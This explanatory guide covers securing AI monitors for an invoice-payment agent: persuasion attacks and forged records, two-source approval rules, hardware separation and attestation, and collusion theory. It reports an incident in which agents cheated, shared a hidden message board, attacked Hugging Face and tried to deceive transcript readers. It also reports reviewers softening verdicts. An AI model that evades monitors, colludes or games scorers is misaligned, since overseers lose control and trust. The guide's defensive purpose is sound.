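Using a better model didn't protect against a forged record. All four models accepted the false details when they appeared in the source they were reading, and caught the fraud when they read a different source. The models differed more in how they responded to planted notes. Opus and Astra ignored all the notes in the sample, while Argon followed one and blocked a correct payment as a result. DeepSeek-V3.2 blocked 45% of correct payments when the justification contained a note written to persuade the smaller models. It was about as easy to persuade as Qwen, which is small enough to run on a laptop, so a company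 can't judge a monitor's resistance to persuasion from its size.

Notes aimed specifically at Opus changed none of 640 verdicts in one series of tests. A second series accidentally revealed a different weakness. Opus refused 30% of correct payments when the invoice contained a line that looked like a trace of tampering, and none when the line was neutral. The other three models refused none in either case. Such caution is reasonable in a monitor, but it gives an outsider a way to delay payments.

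A two-source rule limits how many correct payments are refused. In Zanolini's example, a company uses a rule engine to check the supplier's record and language models to check the invoice and the portal. If the invoice and the portal both look tampered with, and each model independently refuses 30% of correct payments, the two-source rule still pays 91% of them, because the engine approves them and only one model has to agree. A rule requiring all three to approve would pay 49%.

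With Opus and Astra as the monitors, neither a majority vote nor the two-source rule let through a fraud or blocked a correct payment. Requiring every monitor to approve blocked 31% of correct payments, because a forged record also makes the monitors that read it refuse correct payments. With three DeepSeek monitors, every rule that kept frauds out blocked at least 34.5% of correct payments, because one note could persuade all three. Counting sources therefore works better than counting votes mainly when some monitors are persuadable and others are not. If the company has only one monitor per source, the two methods give the same result, since two approvals always come from two sources.

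### Where the results may not apply

Zanolini's study is a preprint by a single author, and all its payments and suppliers are invented. Its attacks forged only one source at a time. The invoice and the portal both come from the supplier, so a real intruder in the supplier's systems might falsify both and defeat a two-source rule. The company would be safer if at least one of the two sources had to be a record of its own that neither the supplier nor the agent can change.

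The monitors' instructions also affected the result. Under the original instructions, one small model approved 6 of 20 plain frauds when it read the supplier's record. Zanolini rewrote the instructions before running any attacks and logged the change, but acknowledges that this probably helps explain why fraud stayed so neatly within one source. A monitor that makes more random mistakes would more often approve a fraud that had already deceived another monitor.

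The two-source rule is safe only if monitors won't approve a fraud because of a note they all read. This condition held for payments, where each monitor could compare an account number with a record. But Zanolini cites work by the research group Redwood Research in which persuasive text led monitors of coding agents to allow harmful actions. If the same text persuades monitors that use different sources, their approvals can satisfy a two-source rule even though they are all wrong.

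Matching records also can't show that a payment should be made. If a fraudster tricks an employee into placing an order, that order will still match the supplier's record and the invoice. The company has to prevent this earlier, by controlling who may place orders and requiring a second person to approve them.

The study covers only facts a monitor can look up. When a directive calls for judgement, two competent monitors may disagree without either being wrong, and the theory then sets a stricter condition, which Zanolini did not test. For the invoice line "additional services, June", the company may have no second record, so several monitors reading the invoice would all rely on one source. The independent evidence is what the buyer remembers ordering, so the gateway should hold the payment and ask the buyer.

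## Running monitors on separate hardware

Zanolini's two-source rule works only if the gateway receives the verdicts that the monitors actually reached. An intruder who controls the machine they run on can replace those verdicts, whichever records the monitors read. A monitor may share any of the following with the main agent, or with another monitor:

- a physical machine, with its memory and disks
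- an operating system, which decides what each program on the machine may touch
- credentials, meaning the passwords and keys that open the company's systems
- a network
- serving software, which loads a model onto the chips, routes requests to it and turns its output into text
- a type of chip
- a data centre, with its power and cooling
- an operator, meaning the people or company with administrator rights

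Separating a monitor from the agent it checks can protect the monitor from tampering, keep one fault from affecting both systems, and give them fewer ways to communicate. Protection from tampering depends most on separate operating systems, credentials and operators, because sharing any of these can give one intruder control of both systems. Avoiding shared faults depends most on using different serving software, chip types and data centres. Restricting shared memory, shared files and network access limits communication, which makes it harder for the systems to coordinate.

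A company can easily mistake one kind of separation for another. If the invoice company moves its second monitor to a data centre in another city, a fire is unlikely to stop both monitors. But if the same administrator account manages both sites, an attacker who steals its password can still get into both.

### Keeping the monitor out of the agent's reach

The agent should have no permission to stop the monitor, edit its instructions or change the gateway's settings. The simplest way to arrange this is to run the monitor under another user account on the same machine. The operating system keeps the accounts apart, so a flaw in it exposes both. Running the monitor in a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system, separates it from the agent with a program smaller than an operating system. If the monitor runs on a separate physical machine, the agent can reach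 it only over the network.

Indirect routes are easier to overlook. An agent that can't log in to the monitor's machine may still be able to edit the file from which the company installs the monitor's instructions. Only the gateway should hold the bank password, so that an agent that gets around the monitor still can't pay anyone.

The monitor's approvals need protection on their way to the gateway, so the monitor can sign each one with a key that only its machine holds. The signature should cover the recipient, the amount and a number that the monitor never uses twice. Otherwise an intruder could attach the approval for a $200 payment to a $20,000 payment, or submit the same payment again.

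Investigators also need a log that programs can add to but not alter. One common method uses hashes, which are short codes computed from data in such a way that changing the data changes the code. Each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Here eₙ is the nth entry, hₙ is its hash, and H is the function that computes hashes. If someone edits an old entry, every later hash stops matching. An intruder who controls the log's machine could recompute the whole chain, so the company should regularly copy the latest hash to a machine with a different administrator. Hashes can't reveal an entry that was false from the start, which is a reason to have the gateway and the bank, rather than the agent, write the payment records.

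A monitor that reviews actions afterwards can send the gateway a signed message every minute to show that it is running, and the gateway can stop all payments if three messages in a row fail to arrive. This gives an intruder an easy way to halt payments, but a late payment usually costs the company less than a stolen one.

The evidence for all these measures comes from long practice in computer security, not from experiments with AI monitors. They should carry over well because they depend on where programs run and who holds the keys, but they don't protect the monitor from being persuaded by text it reads.

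### Remote attestation

Suppose an intruder replaces the monitor with a program that approves everything. The gateway would keep receiving prompt, correctly signed approvals if the intruder also had the monitor's key. Remote attestation, in which the hardware supplies signed proof of what software is running, is meant to expose the substitution. It typically works in four steps:

1. As the machine starts, it computes hashes of the software it loads. These can include the monitor's instructions and the model's weights.
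2. The gateway sends the machine a random number.
3. The processor, or a security chip beside it, signs the hashes and the number with a private key that is tied to the hardware.
4. The gateway checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with a list of versions that the company has approved.

The random number prevents an intruder from replaying an old report. The company can also have the machine release the monitor's signing key only after this check succeeds, so a substitute program never gets the key.

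Like KNOX's signatures, the proof doesn't show that the monitor's verdicts are right. The hashes describe the software the machine loaded, so they may not change if an intruder exploits a flaw in the approved software while it runs. A report from the main processor also doesn't cover the graphics chip, where a language model does most of its computation, unless that chip supplies its own report.

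The company must also trust the manufacturer and rely on the chip's key staying secret. Security researchers have extracted such keys from commercial processors, and whoever has a key can sign false reports. Some of these attacks require physical access to the machine, so attestation gives weaker protection against a dishonest data-centre operator than against a distant intruder. A company that rents its monitor over the internet can use attestation only if the provider offers it. Otherwise, the company has to trust the provider about which model answered.

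### Faults in serving software and chips

A model may answer differently on different hardware, even with the same weights. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three faults that intermittently degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025.

One fault sent some requests for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across servers made it worse, and it affected 16% in the worst hour. On Amazon's platform the misrouted share peaked at 0.18%, and on Google's the fault affected less than 0.0004% of requests. Follow-up requests tended to return to the same wrong server, so a monitor affected by this fault might give a run of poor verdicts.

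Another fault, caused by a wrong setting on the TPU servers of Anthropic's own service, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. This would probably do little harm in a monitor, because a gateway that can't parse a verdict should block the action.

The remaining fault could do more damage to a monitor. To choose each token (a word or part of a word), the serving software ranks the possible tokens by probability. On TPUs, Anthropic used a fast approximate method for this ranking. A bug in the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made the method drop the most likely token. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, depending on how many requests the chips were processing together and whether debugging tools were on. An earlier workaround had hidden the bug, but engineers removed the workaround because they believed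 they had fixed the underlying problem.

When a monitor answers in one word, the most likely token is its verdict. If a software fault drops the token "block", the monitor may answer "allow" instead. Anthropic reports no such case, and its account covers the quality of Claude's answers in general. But its tests missed the faults it describes, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which a monitor can't do in a one-word answer. Anthropic planned to run quality checks continuously on its live systems.

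Neither TPU fault affected Amazon's or Google's platform, so if two copies of one model had been running on separate platforms, neither fault would have affected both. The routing fault was unrelated to chip type. The episode is therefore better evidence for using separate serving systems than for using different chips.

Chips can also make arithmetic errors without reporting them, which engineers call silent data corruption. If the cause is a manufacturing defect or wear in a single chip, a second machine of the same type is enough protection, because its chip is unlikely to have the same defect. A mistake in the chip's design or compiler affects every chip of that type, so avoiding it requires a different type. Most errors in a language model's arithmetic probably change nothing a user would notice, but one that does can look exactly like an ordinary misjudgement by the monitor.

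### The beta factor

Functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with equipment such as emergency shut-off systems, has a simple way to estimate how much a second channel helps. Let p be the chance that one channel fails, and let β, the beta factor, be the share of its failures that come from a cause that strikes both channels. Then

chance that both fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If each channel fails once in 1,000 and β is 5%, the first term is 5 in 100,000 and the second is about 1 in a million. Independent channels would fail together once in a million, so the overlap makes joint failure about fifty times as likely.

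A third channel hardly helps in this model, because the shared cause disables all three. Reducing β to 1% lowers the joint figure to about 11 in a million. Making each channel ten times as reliable and leaving β at 5% lowers it to about 5 in a million. Engineers rarely have enough joint failures to measure β, so they often estimate it from a checklist of design features, such as whether the channels share a room, a power supply or a design team, and the result depends partly on their judgement.

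The effect of a joint failure depends on how the monitors fail. If both crash, the gateway stops making payments, so no fraud gets through. Requiring both to approve makes stoppages more common, because a crash of either monitor stops payments. With the figures above, a stoppage would happen about twice in 1,000 instead of once. To keep payments running, the company needs a spare machine for each monitor. The dangerous failure is both monitors wrongly answering "allow", which capable models will do far more often because of misjudgement than because of hardware faults.

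The formula also applies to misjudgement. The two hypothetical monitors that found all the same cases hard each missed 10% of violations, and 6.76% of violations got past both, which corresponds to a β of about 66%. Moving the monitors to separate machines would barely reduce that figure.

### What aircraft makers kept separate

Aircraft have used separate command and monitoring computers for decades. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, by Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, describes each Airbus flight-control computer as two computers placed side by side. The command channel moves a control surface, such as the elevator on the tail, and the monitoring channel checks the command channel. Each has its own processor, memory, power supply and software.

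Briere, Favre and Traverse (2001) describe the comparison in *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft*. The monitoring channel calculates where the surface should be and compares this with where it is. If the difference exceeds a threshold for long enough, the computer disconnects itself and another takes over. The monitoring and control wires follow different routes, and the computers sit in three places, so that damage to one part of the aircraft can't destroy them all.

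The command and monitoring channels of an Airbus flight-control computer use basically the same hardware design, but Airbus uses different processors in different types of computer. On the A320, one type uses the 68010 processor and the other the 80186, and separate teams designed and built them. If a flaw in one processor disables every computer of that type, the other type can still fly the aircraft. Each type has separate software for command and monitoring, which makes four packages where one could suffice. One type is also deliberately simpler, which Traverse and colleagues consider more robust. A rule engine used alongside a language model has a similar advantage.

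Airbus engineers report two flights on which this difference between the computers helped. On an A320, the air conditioning failed, and both computers of one type stopped in the heat because a batch contained a component with the wrong temperature range. On an A340, an unusual failure of a single component temporarily disabled all three primary computers. These incidents are evidence of a benefit, but two are too few to determine how much the extra design work contributed to the fleet's safety record, and the engineers were describing their own company's system.

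Airbus also found that independent design teams were increasingly likely to choose some of the same components, because fewer suppliers remained. It now has the teams agree on which different parts each will use. The invoice company should expect the same problem with AI providers, since two rivals may rent servers from the same cloud company. It has to ask both providers where their models run.

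A monitoring channel can break without anyone noticing until the channel it watches also fails. Airbus computers therefore test themselves when the aircraft powers up, at least once a day. The invoice company could send its monitors a fake payment with a wrong account number every morning and halt real payments if they approve it. Briere and colleagues add that using different software does not reduce the effort needed to make each version good.

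*Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers* (Yeh, 1998) reports that the aircraft has three of every hardware resource, including electrical power, hydraulics and communication paths. It has three primary flight computers, each with three processing units called lanes. Flight International reports that the three computers have the same design, but the lanes inside each one have different microprocessors and separate power supplies.

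*Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001) explains that the three lanes in each flight computer calculate the same thing, and if one gives a wrong output, the other two exclude it. Each computer then compares its command with those of the other two computers and uses the middle value. This works well for a rudder angle, because one wildly wrong number can never be in the middle. Approvals aren't on a numerical scale, so taking the middle of "approve", "approve" and "block" is the same as taking a majority vote and has the same weaknesses on hard cases.

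Boeing used common software on the three processors. The original plan was to write it in three languages, which Pilgrim, of the supplier BAE Systems, names as C, Ada and PLM, but Boeing settled on one Ada program, which it translated for each processor. Press critics quoted experts who said that Boeing "defied the principles" of dissimilar redundancy. Hill (1997), the 777's former chief engineer for embedded software, defends the choice in *Comments on aspects of Mary Schiavo's book "Flying Blind, Flying Safe"*, replying that both approaches have advantages and disadvantages, that Boeing chose after long study, and that the change raised its costs in the short term.

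The 777's use of different processors protects against a flaw in one type, but a mistake in the common program could affect all nine lanes. Separately written programs might have avoided some mistakes in the common one, but Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that they would have shared others. A single program also lets engineers concentrate their testing on it. Running one well-tested monitor on several kinds of chip resembles the 777's design, and using different monitors as well is closer to the A320's.

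In both designs, a bad input that reaches every processor can get past them all, even if the processors differ. In 2005, a Boeing 777 on autopilot had a serious in-flight upset on its way from Australia to Malaysia. Johnson and Holloway, of the University of Glasgow and NASA, quote the investigators' finding that the software had accepted readings from an accelerometer already known to be faulty. The flight computers and the autopilot then used those readings.

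### Choosing which separations to buy

If two monitors read the same invoice, their models and machines affect the risks as follows:

| | Same model | Different models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Same machine** | Both probably accept the same forgery. One intruder can disable both. | One may catch a forgery that the other accepts. One intruder can still disable both. |
| **Separate machines** | Both probably accept the same forgery. An intruder has to break into each machine. | One may catch a forgery that the other accepts. An intruder has to break into each machine. |

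The bottom row assumes that the machines have different administrators and passwords. Without those, the intruder needs only one break-in.

The experiments with AI monitors described so far varied the models, the prompts and the sources, but not the machines, so the case for separate machines comes from computer security, aircraft and incidents such as Anthropic's. This is enough to justify removing the agent's access to the monitor, which costs little and removes an obvious way to tamper with it. The case for paying extra for a second type of chip is much weaker, at least for invoices, because a gateway, unlike an aircraft, can stop and wait when a monitor fails.

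The invoice company could therefore start by moving the gateway and the rule engine to a small machine that the agent can't log in to, and assigning it an administrator who doesn't manage the agent. The language-model monitor can run elsewhere, under separate credentials. If the company later adds another language-model monitor, it should preferably use a different serving system.

Monitors on separate machines can't pass messages through shared memory or local files, but they still need some connections. If each monitor can read what the others write to the log, they can communicate through it. The company should let each monitor write to the log but not read it, and allow it to connect only to the gateway and the source it checks.

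## Preventing collusion between monitors and the main agent

Closing the log to the monitors removes one way for them to exchange messages, but a monitor can favour the main agent without receiving any. Suppose the invoice agent tries to send $30,000 to an account that nobody has confirmed by phone, and the monitor approves. They may have an explicit agreement, made when the agent secretly sent the monitor a message asking for approval. They may instead be cooperating tacitly, if the monitor recognised the agent as a copy of its own model and expected copies to cover for each other. Or the monitor may have been lenient because it found the supplier's email plausible.

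Even simple programs can learn to cooperate tacitly. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites simulations by Calvano and colleagues in which pricing programs, each learning separately, learned to charge more than they would in a competitive market. The programs exchanged no messages, and nobody had written them to collude.

The company sees the same approval in each case, but the remedy depends on the cause. Restricting communication can prevent an explicit agreement but not tacit cooperation, and neither isolation nor using a rival's model reliably fixes a monitor that is easy to persuade. Idowu and colleagues also warn that models with similar training can look coordinated when they are only reacting alike to the same input. A run of joint misses is therefore weak evidence of collusion, since honest monitors would also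 miss the same forgeries if they all found them hard to detect.

### Drexler's conditions

A common objection to having AI systems check each other is that very capable systems would collude, which would make the extra monitors useless. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) answers that designers control most of the conditions that collusion depends on. He was writing about superintelligent question-answering systems, some proposing answers and others criticising them, but the conditions also apply to monitors. His original list has five pairs of conditions, and his 2025 restatement, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, adds communication.

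| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when | What the invoice company can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| there are few actors | there are many | Use several monitors |
| it can succeed without everyone | one defector ruins it | Let any monitor stop a payment or alert a person |
| the actors have similar histories and goals | they differ, or have opposed goals | Use different lineages, and have one monitor look for faults in the others' approvals |
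| information flows freely | it flows only through limited channels | Connect each monitor only to the gateway and its source |
| decisions repeat and everyone can see them | each decision stands alone and most are hidden | Start each check in a new conversation, without the other verdicts |
| everyone knows all of this | they lack that knowledge | Don't tell a monitor which models the others use |

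Drexler adds that designers have ordinary reasons to prefer the conditions that make collusion harder. For example, competing proposals improve the quality of answers, and varied critics help find bad ones.

The approval rule determines how many monitors have to collude with the agent. If every monitor must approve a payment, all of them have to collude, which becomes harder with each added monitor. Under Zanolini's two-source rule, two colluding monitors on different sources are enough, so each added monitor gives the agent another potential accomplice. Zanolini's study didn't test this, since its monitors had no reason to collude. A company worried about both forgery and collusion could keep the two-source rule for routine payments and let a single objection hold a large one until a person has looked at it.

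### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superintelligent AI to be disastrous by default, objected when Drexler posted the argument online in 2022. He argued that if twenty systems, all much smarter than people, would each get a better outcome by cooperating than by informing on each other, it is hubris to expect them to fail. In his view, each could work out how the others are likely to reason, then cooperate with those it expects to cooperate in return. They wouldn't need similar goals, because systems can gain from a deal unless their goals are nearly opposite. People couldn't join the deal, because they can't predict the systems' reasoning well enough.

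Drexler replied that one arrangement that fails does not refute him, because he claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion. A critic would need strong grounds for thinking that collusion defeats practically all of them. He also rejects the assumption that the twenty minds would have plans of their own, since a system can perform a task at a superhuman level without pursuing goals beyond that task. In his 2019 report, he adds that systems clever enough to infer each other's existence would also infer that some of the others have adversarial roles, which makes joint deception risky.

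Another participant pointed out that designers need to know which arrangements are likely to work, and that nobody knew how to stop copies of one model from colluding. Drexler accepted that designers must sometimes treat several copies as a single source of information. Yudkowsky conceded that relatively weak systems might fail to cooperate, but doubted that they could do enough to prevent a catastrophe caused by stronger ones.

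That concession covers much of what the invoice company needs. A monitor that judges one payment in a new conversation, with no stake in where the money goes, has no obvious deal to make with the agent. The objection becomes more serious as models get better at predicting each other. Copies of the same model can already do this more easily, because each can use its own reaction to predict the other's.

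### How much each extra monitor adds

Suppose several monitors could all collude with the agent, and each has a 10% chance of reporting a violation instead. If n monitors decide independently, the chance that all of them stay silent is 0.9ⁿ, which is 59% for five monitors and 12% for twenty. If they always make the same decision, the chance is 90% no matter how many there are.

Real monitors probably lie somewhere between these extremes. Let a be the chance that something they share, such as their training, settles the decision for all of them at once. Then

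chance of silence = a × 0.9 + (1 − a) × 0.9ⁿ

If a is one half, twenty monitors stay silent 51% of the time, and no number of monitors can bring the figure below 45%. That limit comes from the shared cause, as with the beta factor for hardware.

The company should therefore count lineages as well as monitors. If copies of the same model decide alike and different models decide independently, twenty monitors consisting of five copies of each of four models would all stay silent 66% of the time.

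The 10% figure is hypothetical, and it could mean two things. One model in ten might always report while the rest never do, in which case asking a silent model again never helps. Or every model might report on one attempt in ten, in which case asking one model twenty times works as well as asking twenty models once each. The company can get some idea of which is closer to the truth by giving one monitor the same test violation repeatedly, each time in a new conversation.

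### The price of an honest report

Economists have studied how to get a supervisor to report on an agent instead of colluding with it. Jean Tirole's 1986 paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* describes a principal, an agent and a supervisor who sometimes obtains proof of something the agent wants to hide. The agent can bribe the supervisor to suppress this proof, but the supervisor can't forge proof.

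In a simplified version, s is what the agent gains if the proof stays hidden, and k is the share of a bribe's value that reaches the supervisor, since secret payments are awkward to arrange. The agent will spend at most s, so the supervisor can receive at most k × s. If r is the reward that the principal pays for presenting the proof, honest reporting is worthwhile when

r ≥ k × s

Suppose a dishonest human clerk stands to gain $10,000 from a false payment. If 40% of any bribe is lost in hiding it, the clerk's supervisor can receive at most $6,000, so the company has to offer the supervisor at least that much for reporting the fraud. The company can lower the reward it needs to offer by limiting how much one clerk can pay out, which reduces s, or by making bribes harder to pass, which reduces k.

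Adding supervisors also lowers the reward needed. If five people each hold the proof and any one of them can report alone, the clerk has to buy the silence of all five. A reward of $1,200 for a lone informer is then enough, provided the five decide separately. This example illustrates Drexler's point about defectors.

Who chooses and pays the supervisor also matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to hire the auditors who certified their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a field experiment in which some plants instead got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others would re-measure some of the readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and their plants later polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the choice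 of auditor, the payment or the re-measuring.

The essay *Who Audits the Auditors?* uses the Gujarat experiment as an analogy for AI auditing. At the invoice company, the agent's vendor and a manager with a target for paying invoices on time would both benefit from a monitor that rarely interrupts the agent. Someone other than the vendor or that manager should choose and pay for the monitor, and a person should recheck a random sample of its approvals.

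### What "reward" can mean for an AI monitor

An AI monitor has no use for $6,000. The closest equivalent is the score a model receives in training, which makes the behaviour that was scored highly more likely in future. But developers usually stop updating the model's weights before a company starts using it, so the monitor receives no such reward when it reports an invoice. Rewarding reports in training therefore helps only if the habit carries over to real payments.

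Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which pricing programs on rival platforms reliably learned to collude. When the researchers penalised prices above the market average during learning, collusion fell sharply as the penalty grew, and came close to zero. A price above the average is easy to detect, but a monitor that deliberately stays silent leaves no such signal, so its trainers have to plant violations and check which ones it reports.

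Training also has to penalise false alarms, because an AI monitor, unlike Tirole's supervisor, can report something it can't prove. Suppose a correct report earns r points, a false alarm costs f points and silence scores zero. If the monitor puts the probability of a violation at p, it maximises its score by reporting whenever

p > f / (r + f)

A monitor gains r for reporting a real violation and loses f for a false report. If r and f are equal, it reports anything it considers more likely than not to be a violation. If r is nine times f, it reports anything it considers more than 10% likely to be one. A larger reward therefore makes the monitor less willing to stay silent, but the monitor also refers more legitimate payments to a person.

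A company that buys a finished monitor can't retrain it, but it can regularly replace monitors that miss planted violations. The remaining monitors will tend to be those that report violations, whether or not any of them values being kept. The company can also base part of the vendor's pay on these results, which gives the vendor a financial reason to train monitors that report violations. The monitor's instructions could also promise it credit for honest reports, but the company would have to test whether the promise affects its reporting.

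### Borrowing from cartels and public offices

Idowu and colleagues collect the measures people use against collusion and suggest an AI counterpart for each. Most of these counterparts still need testing.

One way to deter collusion is to reward the first participant to report it. When European regulators broke up a cartel of truck makers, MAN escaped a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. The paper suggests giving similar immunity to the first AI agent that hands over records of a pattern of collusion, with smaller benefits for later reports. It also suggests dedicated whistleblower agents that watch the others and earn a bounty for each confirmed finding.

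The paper acknowledges several difficulties. Agents might accuse others falsely, or take turns colluding and reporting to collect the rewards. An agent that has drifted into tacit cooperation may have no internal concept of collusion, and so nothing to confess. Developers can also easily copy, modify or restart an agent, which erases the history that any punishment depends on.

Rewards and reputations require an agent with a lasting identity, which conflicts with Drexler's condition that decisions carry no history from one case to the next. The company can partly meet both requirements by keeping the history itself. Each monitor checks a payment with no memory of earlier ones, while the company records what every monitor approved and retires those with bad records.

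Rotation suits AI monitors better. Public agencies rotate their inspectors so that none gets too close to the firms they inspect, and the paper proposes rotating model versions, partners and oversight settings. A monitor that starts every check in a new conversation can't form a relationship, but rotation also limits the damage from one bad monitor. Suppose one of three monitors colludes with the agent and the other two catch every fraud. If the company picks one monitor at random and keeps it, the agent has a 33% chance of getting five fraudulent payments through undetected. If the company picks a monitor at random for each payment, the chance is 0.4%. Rotation doesn't lower the 33% chance that the first fraud succeeds, and it would achieve little among copies of one model.

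To keep duties separate, the people who tune the agent for performance should not set a monitor's alarm thresholds or decide how to respond to its alarms. At the invoice company, this could be as simple as having the payments team run the agent while the internal auditor controls the monitor's instructions.

Idowu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Keppo and colleagues in which increasing the number of language-model agents and increasing their variety each reduced collusion. This gives Drexler's view some experimental support, but most of this research uses market games, which are a different task from deciding whether to report another agent.

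### The agents that found each other

The largest known case of unwanted cooperation among AI agents occurred during a security test that OpenAI ran in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Many had impossible tasks and began looking for ways to cheat. They discovered a shared software service where they could leave text for each other, and used it as a message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there within a week. Some 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find clues about how the automated scorer worked.

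Having many actors did not prevent this, but most of Drexler's other conditions favoured cooperation. About 95% of the participants were instances of one research model, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same developer. They shared a problem and could write freely. The plan also didn't need everyone, so when at least one agent judged the attack malicious and decided to stay out, this didn't stop the others. A monitor whose approval the gateway required would have had much more power to stop the attack.

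The episode also shows how hard it is to keep a channel closed. OpenAI had replaced the service with a fresh copy on 6 July, which erased the messages on an earlier board, but agents were posting again by 8 July. The investigators also found several other routes that the agents used on a smaller scale.

The agents' motives complicate the economic remedies. Tirole's supervisor stays silent only if it gains by doing so, but some of these agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks because the results would help the group. One described its contribution as altruistic. Another abandoned a similar plan after weighing the small benefit against the risk to its own score, so self-interest still played a part. One researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain some of this behavior. If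 so, training models to work well in teams may make them worse at reporting on their teammates.

None of these agents was serving as a monitor. They expected a model to read their transcripts and tried to deceive it, but they did not try to recruit it. The incident is strong evidence that agents from one developer can cooperate on a large scale against the wishes of the people running them, but it does not show whether a monitor would join in.

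### Reviewers that took the agent's side

The investigation did produce some incidental evidence about AI reviewers. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. These reviewers often accepted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under a harmless description, and the reviewer's account did not make the deception clear. A second reviewer of the case suggested that the first might have exaggerated, because the agent had approval from the other agents on the board.

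Wijk and colleagues saw no plain lies but could not rule out deception. Sol may have shown favouritism, because the group it was reviewing included other instances of Sol. A model may also sympathise with whatever account it has just read, whoever wrote it. Distinguishing between these two explanations would require a reviewer from another developer to read the same transcripts. The investigators improved the results somewhat by changing their prompts, which fits ordinary leniency a little better than a determined effort to protect other agents.

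*Who Audits the Auditors?* reports a small experiment that isolates the effect of an explanation on an auditor's verdict. In 150 borderline cases about purchases, access to systems and the release of AI models, one AI made a decision and another audited it. The first AI had some evidence for its decision, but not enough to satisfy the policy. The auditor gave a private verdict, and then the first AI usually got a chance to respond. In 12% of cases, the auditor objected at first but changed its verdict to "compliant", sometimes with caveats, although the response contained no new evidence. Reminding the auditor to stay independent lowered this to 4%.

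When the first AI had no chance to respond, the auditor wrongly approved none of 25 decisions. With so few cases, the true rate could still be about 11%, so that comparison is weak evidence. The changed verdicts are more informative because the auditor had already noticed the gap in the evidence. They also show that an auditor can change its verdict without any secret agreement with the AI it is checking.

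The essay suggests that an auditor should withdraw an objection only after receiving evidence that answers it, or after explaining why it no longer matters. The invoice company could have its gateway enforce part of this rule. If a monitor objects that there is no record of a phone call, the gateway should not release the payment just because the agent writes a well-written paragraph, though it could do so if a new entry appears in the call log. The rule would sometimes reject a good argument that only reinterprets existing facts, so a person can consider such arguments when the payment is large.

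### Testing for favouritism

One way to test a monitor for favouritism is to show it the same violations attributed to different agents and compare how often it reports them. The company might prepare 200 payments that break a directive and show each to the monitor three times, always in a new conversation. One version attributes the payment to an agent running on the monitor's own model, another to an agent on a different model from the same developer, and the third to an agent on a rival developer's model. The amounts, accounts and supporting records stay the same.

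Suppose the monitor reports 90% of the violations attributed to the rival and 80% of those attributed to its own model. With 200 separate violations in each group, the 95% interval for the gap is about 3 to 17 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. With 50 in each group, the interval would include zero. Using the same violations under every label usually makes the comparison more precise. The company should also include compliant payments in the test, because a monitor that raises fewer false alarms about its own model as well may be applying a looser standard to everything that model does.

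Labels alone may not be enough, because a monitor might recognise another copy from its writing. In a second round, each model writes an explanation for the same payment, and the company tests the explanations with both correct and incorrect labels. If the reporting rate changes with the label, the monitor is responding to the writer's stated identity. A rate that changes with the text could reflect either a familiar style or a persuasive argument.

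The company can also vary what a report will lead to. Half of the time, it tells the monitor that a report will only block the payment. The other half, it tells the monitor that a report will cause the company to shut the agent down. Any monitor might report less often in the second case, but a larger drop when the agent runs on the monitor's own model than when it runs on a rival's would suggest that the monitor favors its own model.

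It helps to ask the monitor separately about facts that a program has already checked, such as whether the account on the payment matches the confirmed one.

| Result | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Reports drop when the label names the monitor's own model | Favouritism based on identity |
| Reports drop only when the agent's explanation is present | Persuasion, or reasoning that the two models share |
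| Reports drop for its own model mainly when a report means shutdown | Shielding |
| The facts are right, but reports are low for every model | General leniency, or confusion about what to report |
| The facts are wrong for every model | Lack of skill |

Khullar and colleagues found that naming the author barely changed a model's ratings in a new conversation, which is a reason to expect small gaps. But their models were only rating work, whereas a monitor's report could lead to an agent being shut down. A monitor that suspects a test might also report every violation during it. Equal reporting rates are therefore only mildly reassuring, though a large gap is a good reason to reject a monitor.

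## Testing a monitoring arrangement before relying on it

A monitor that treats every agent alike may still miss too many violations, and two good monitors may miss the same ones. The invoice company can find out whether its monitors have either problem only by testing them together on cases where it already knows the right answer. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) says that such measurements could help determine how much and what kind of monitoring an agent needs.

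### Running every monitor on the same cases

The company can run the test in six steps:

1. Write down the limits first: the highest joint miss rate the company will accept, and the number of flags its staff can review each month.
2. Collect violations of every directive, both real ones from the company's history and planted ones.
3. Collect ordinary actions from the agent's records. Include awkward but legitimate ones, such as a supplier that really did change banks.
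4. Set each monitor's threshold for raising a flag on one part of the ordinary actions, and keep the rest for the test.
5. Run every monitor on the same cases, giving each one exactly what it will read in operation.
6. Record each verdict separately, with one row per case and one column per monitor.

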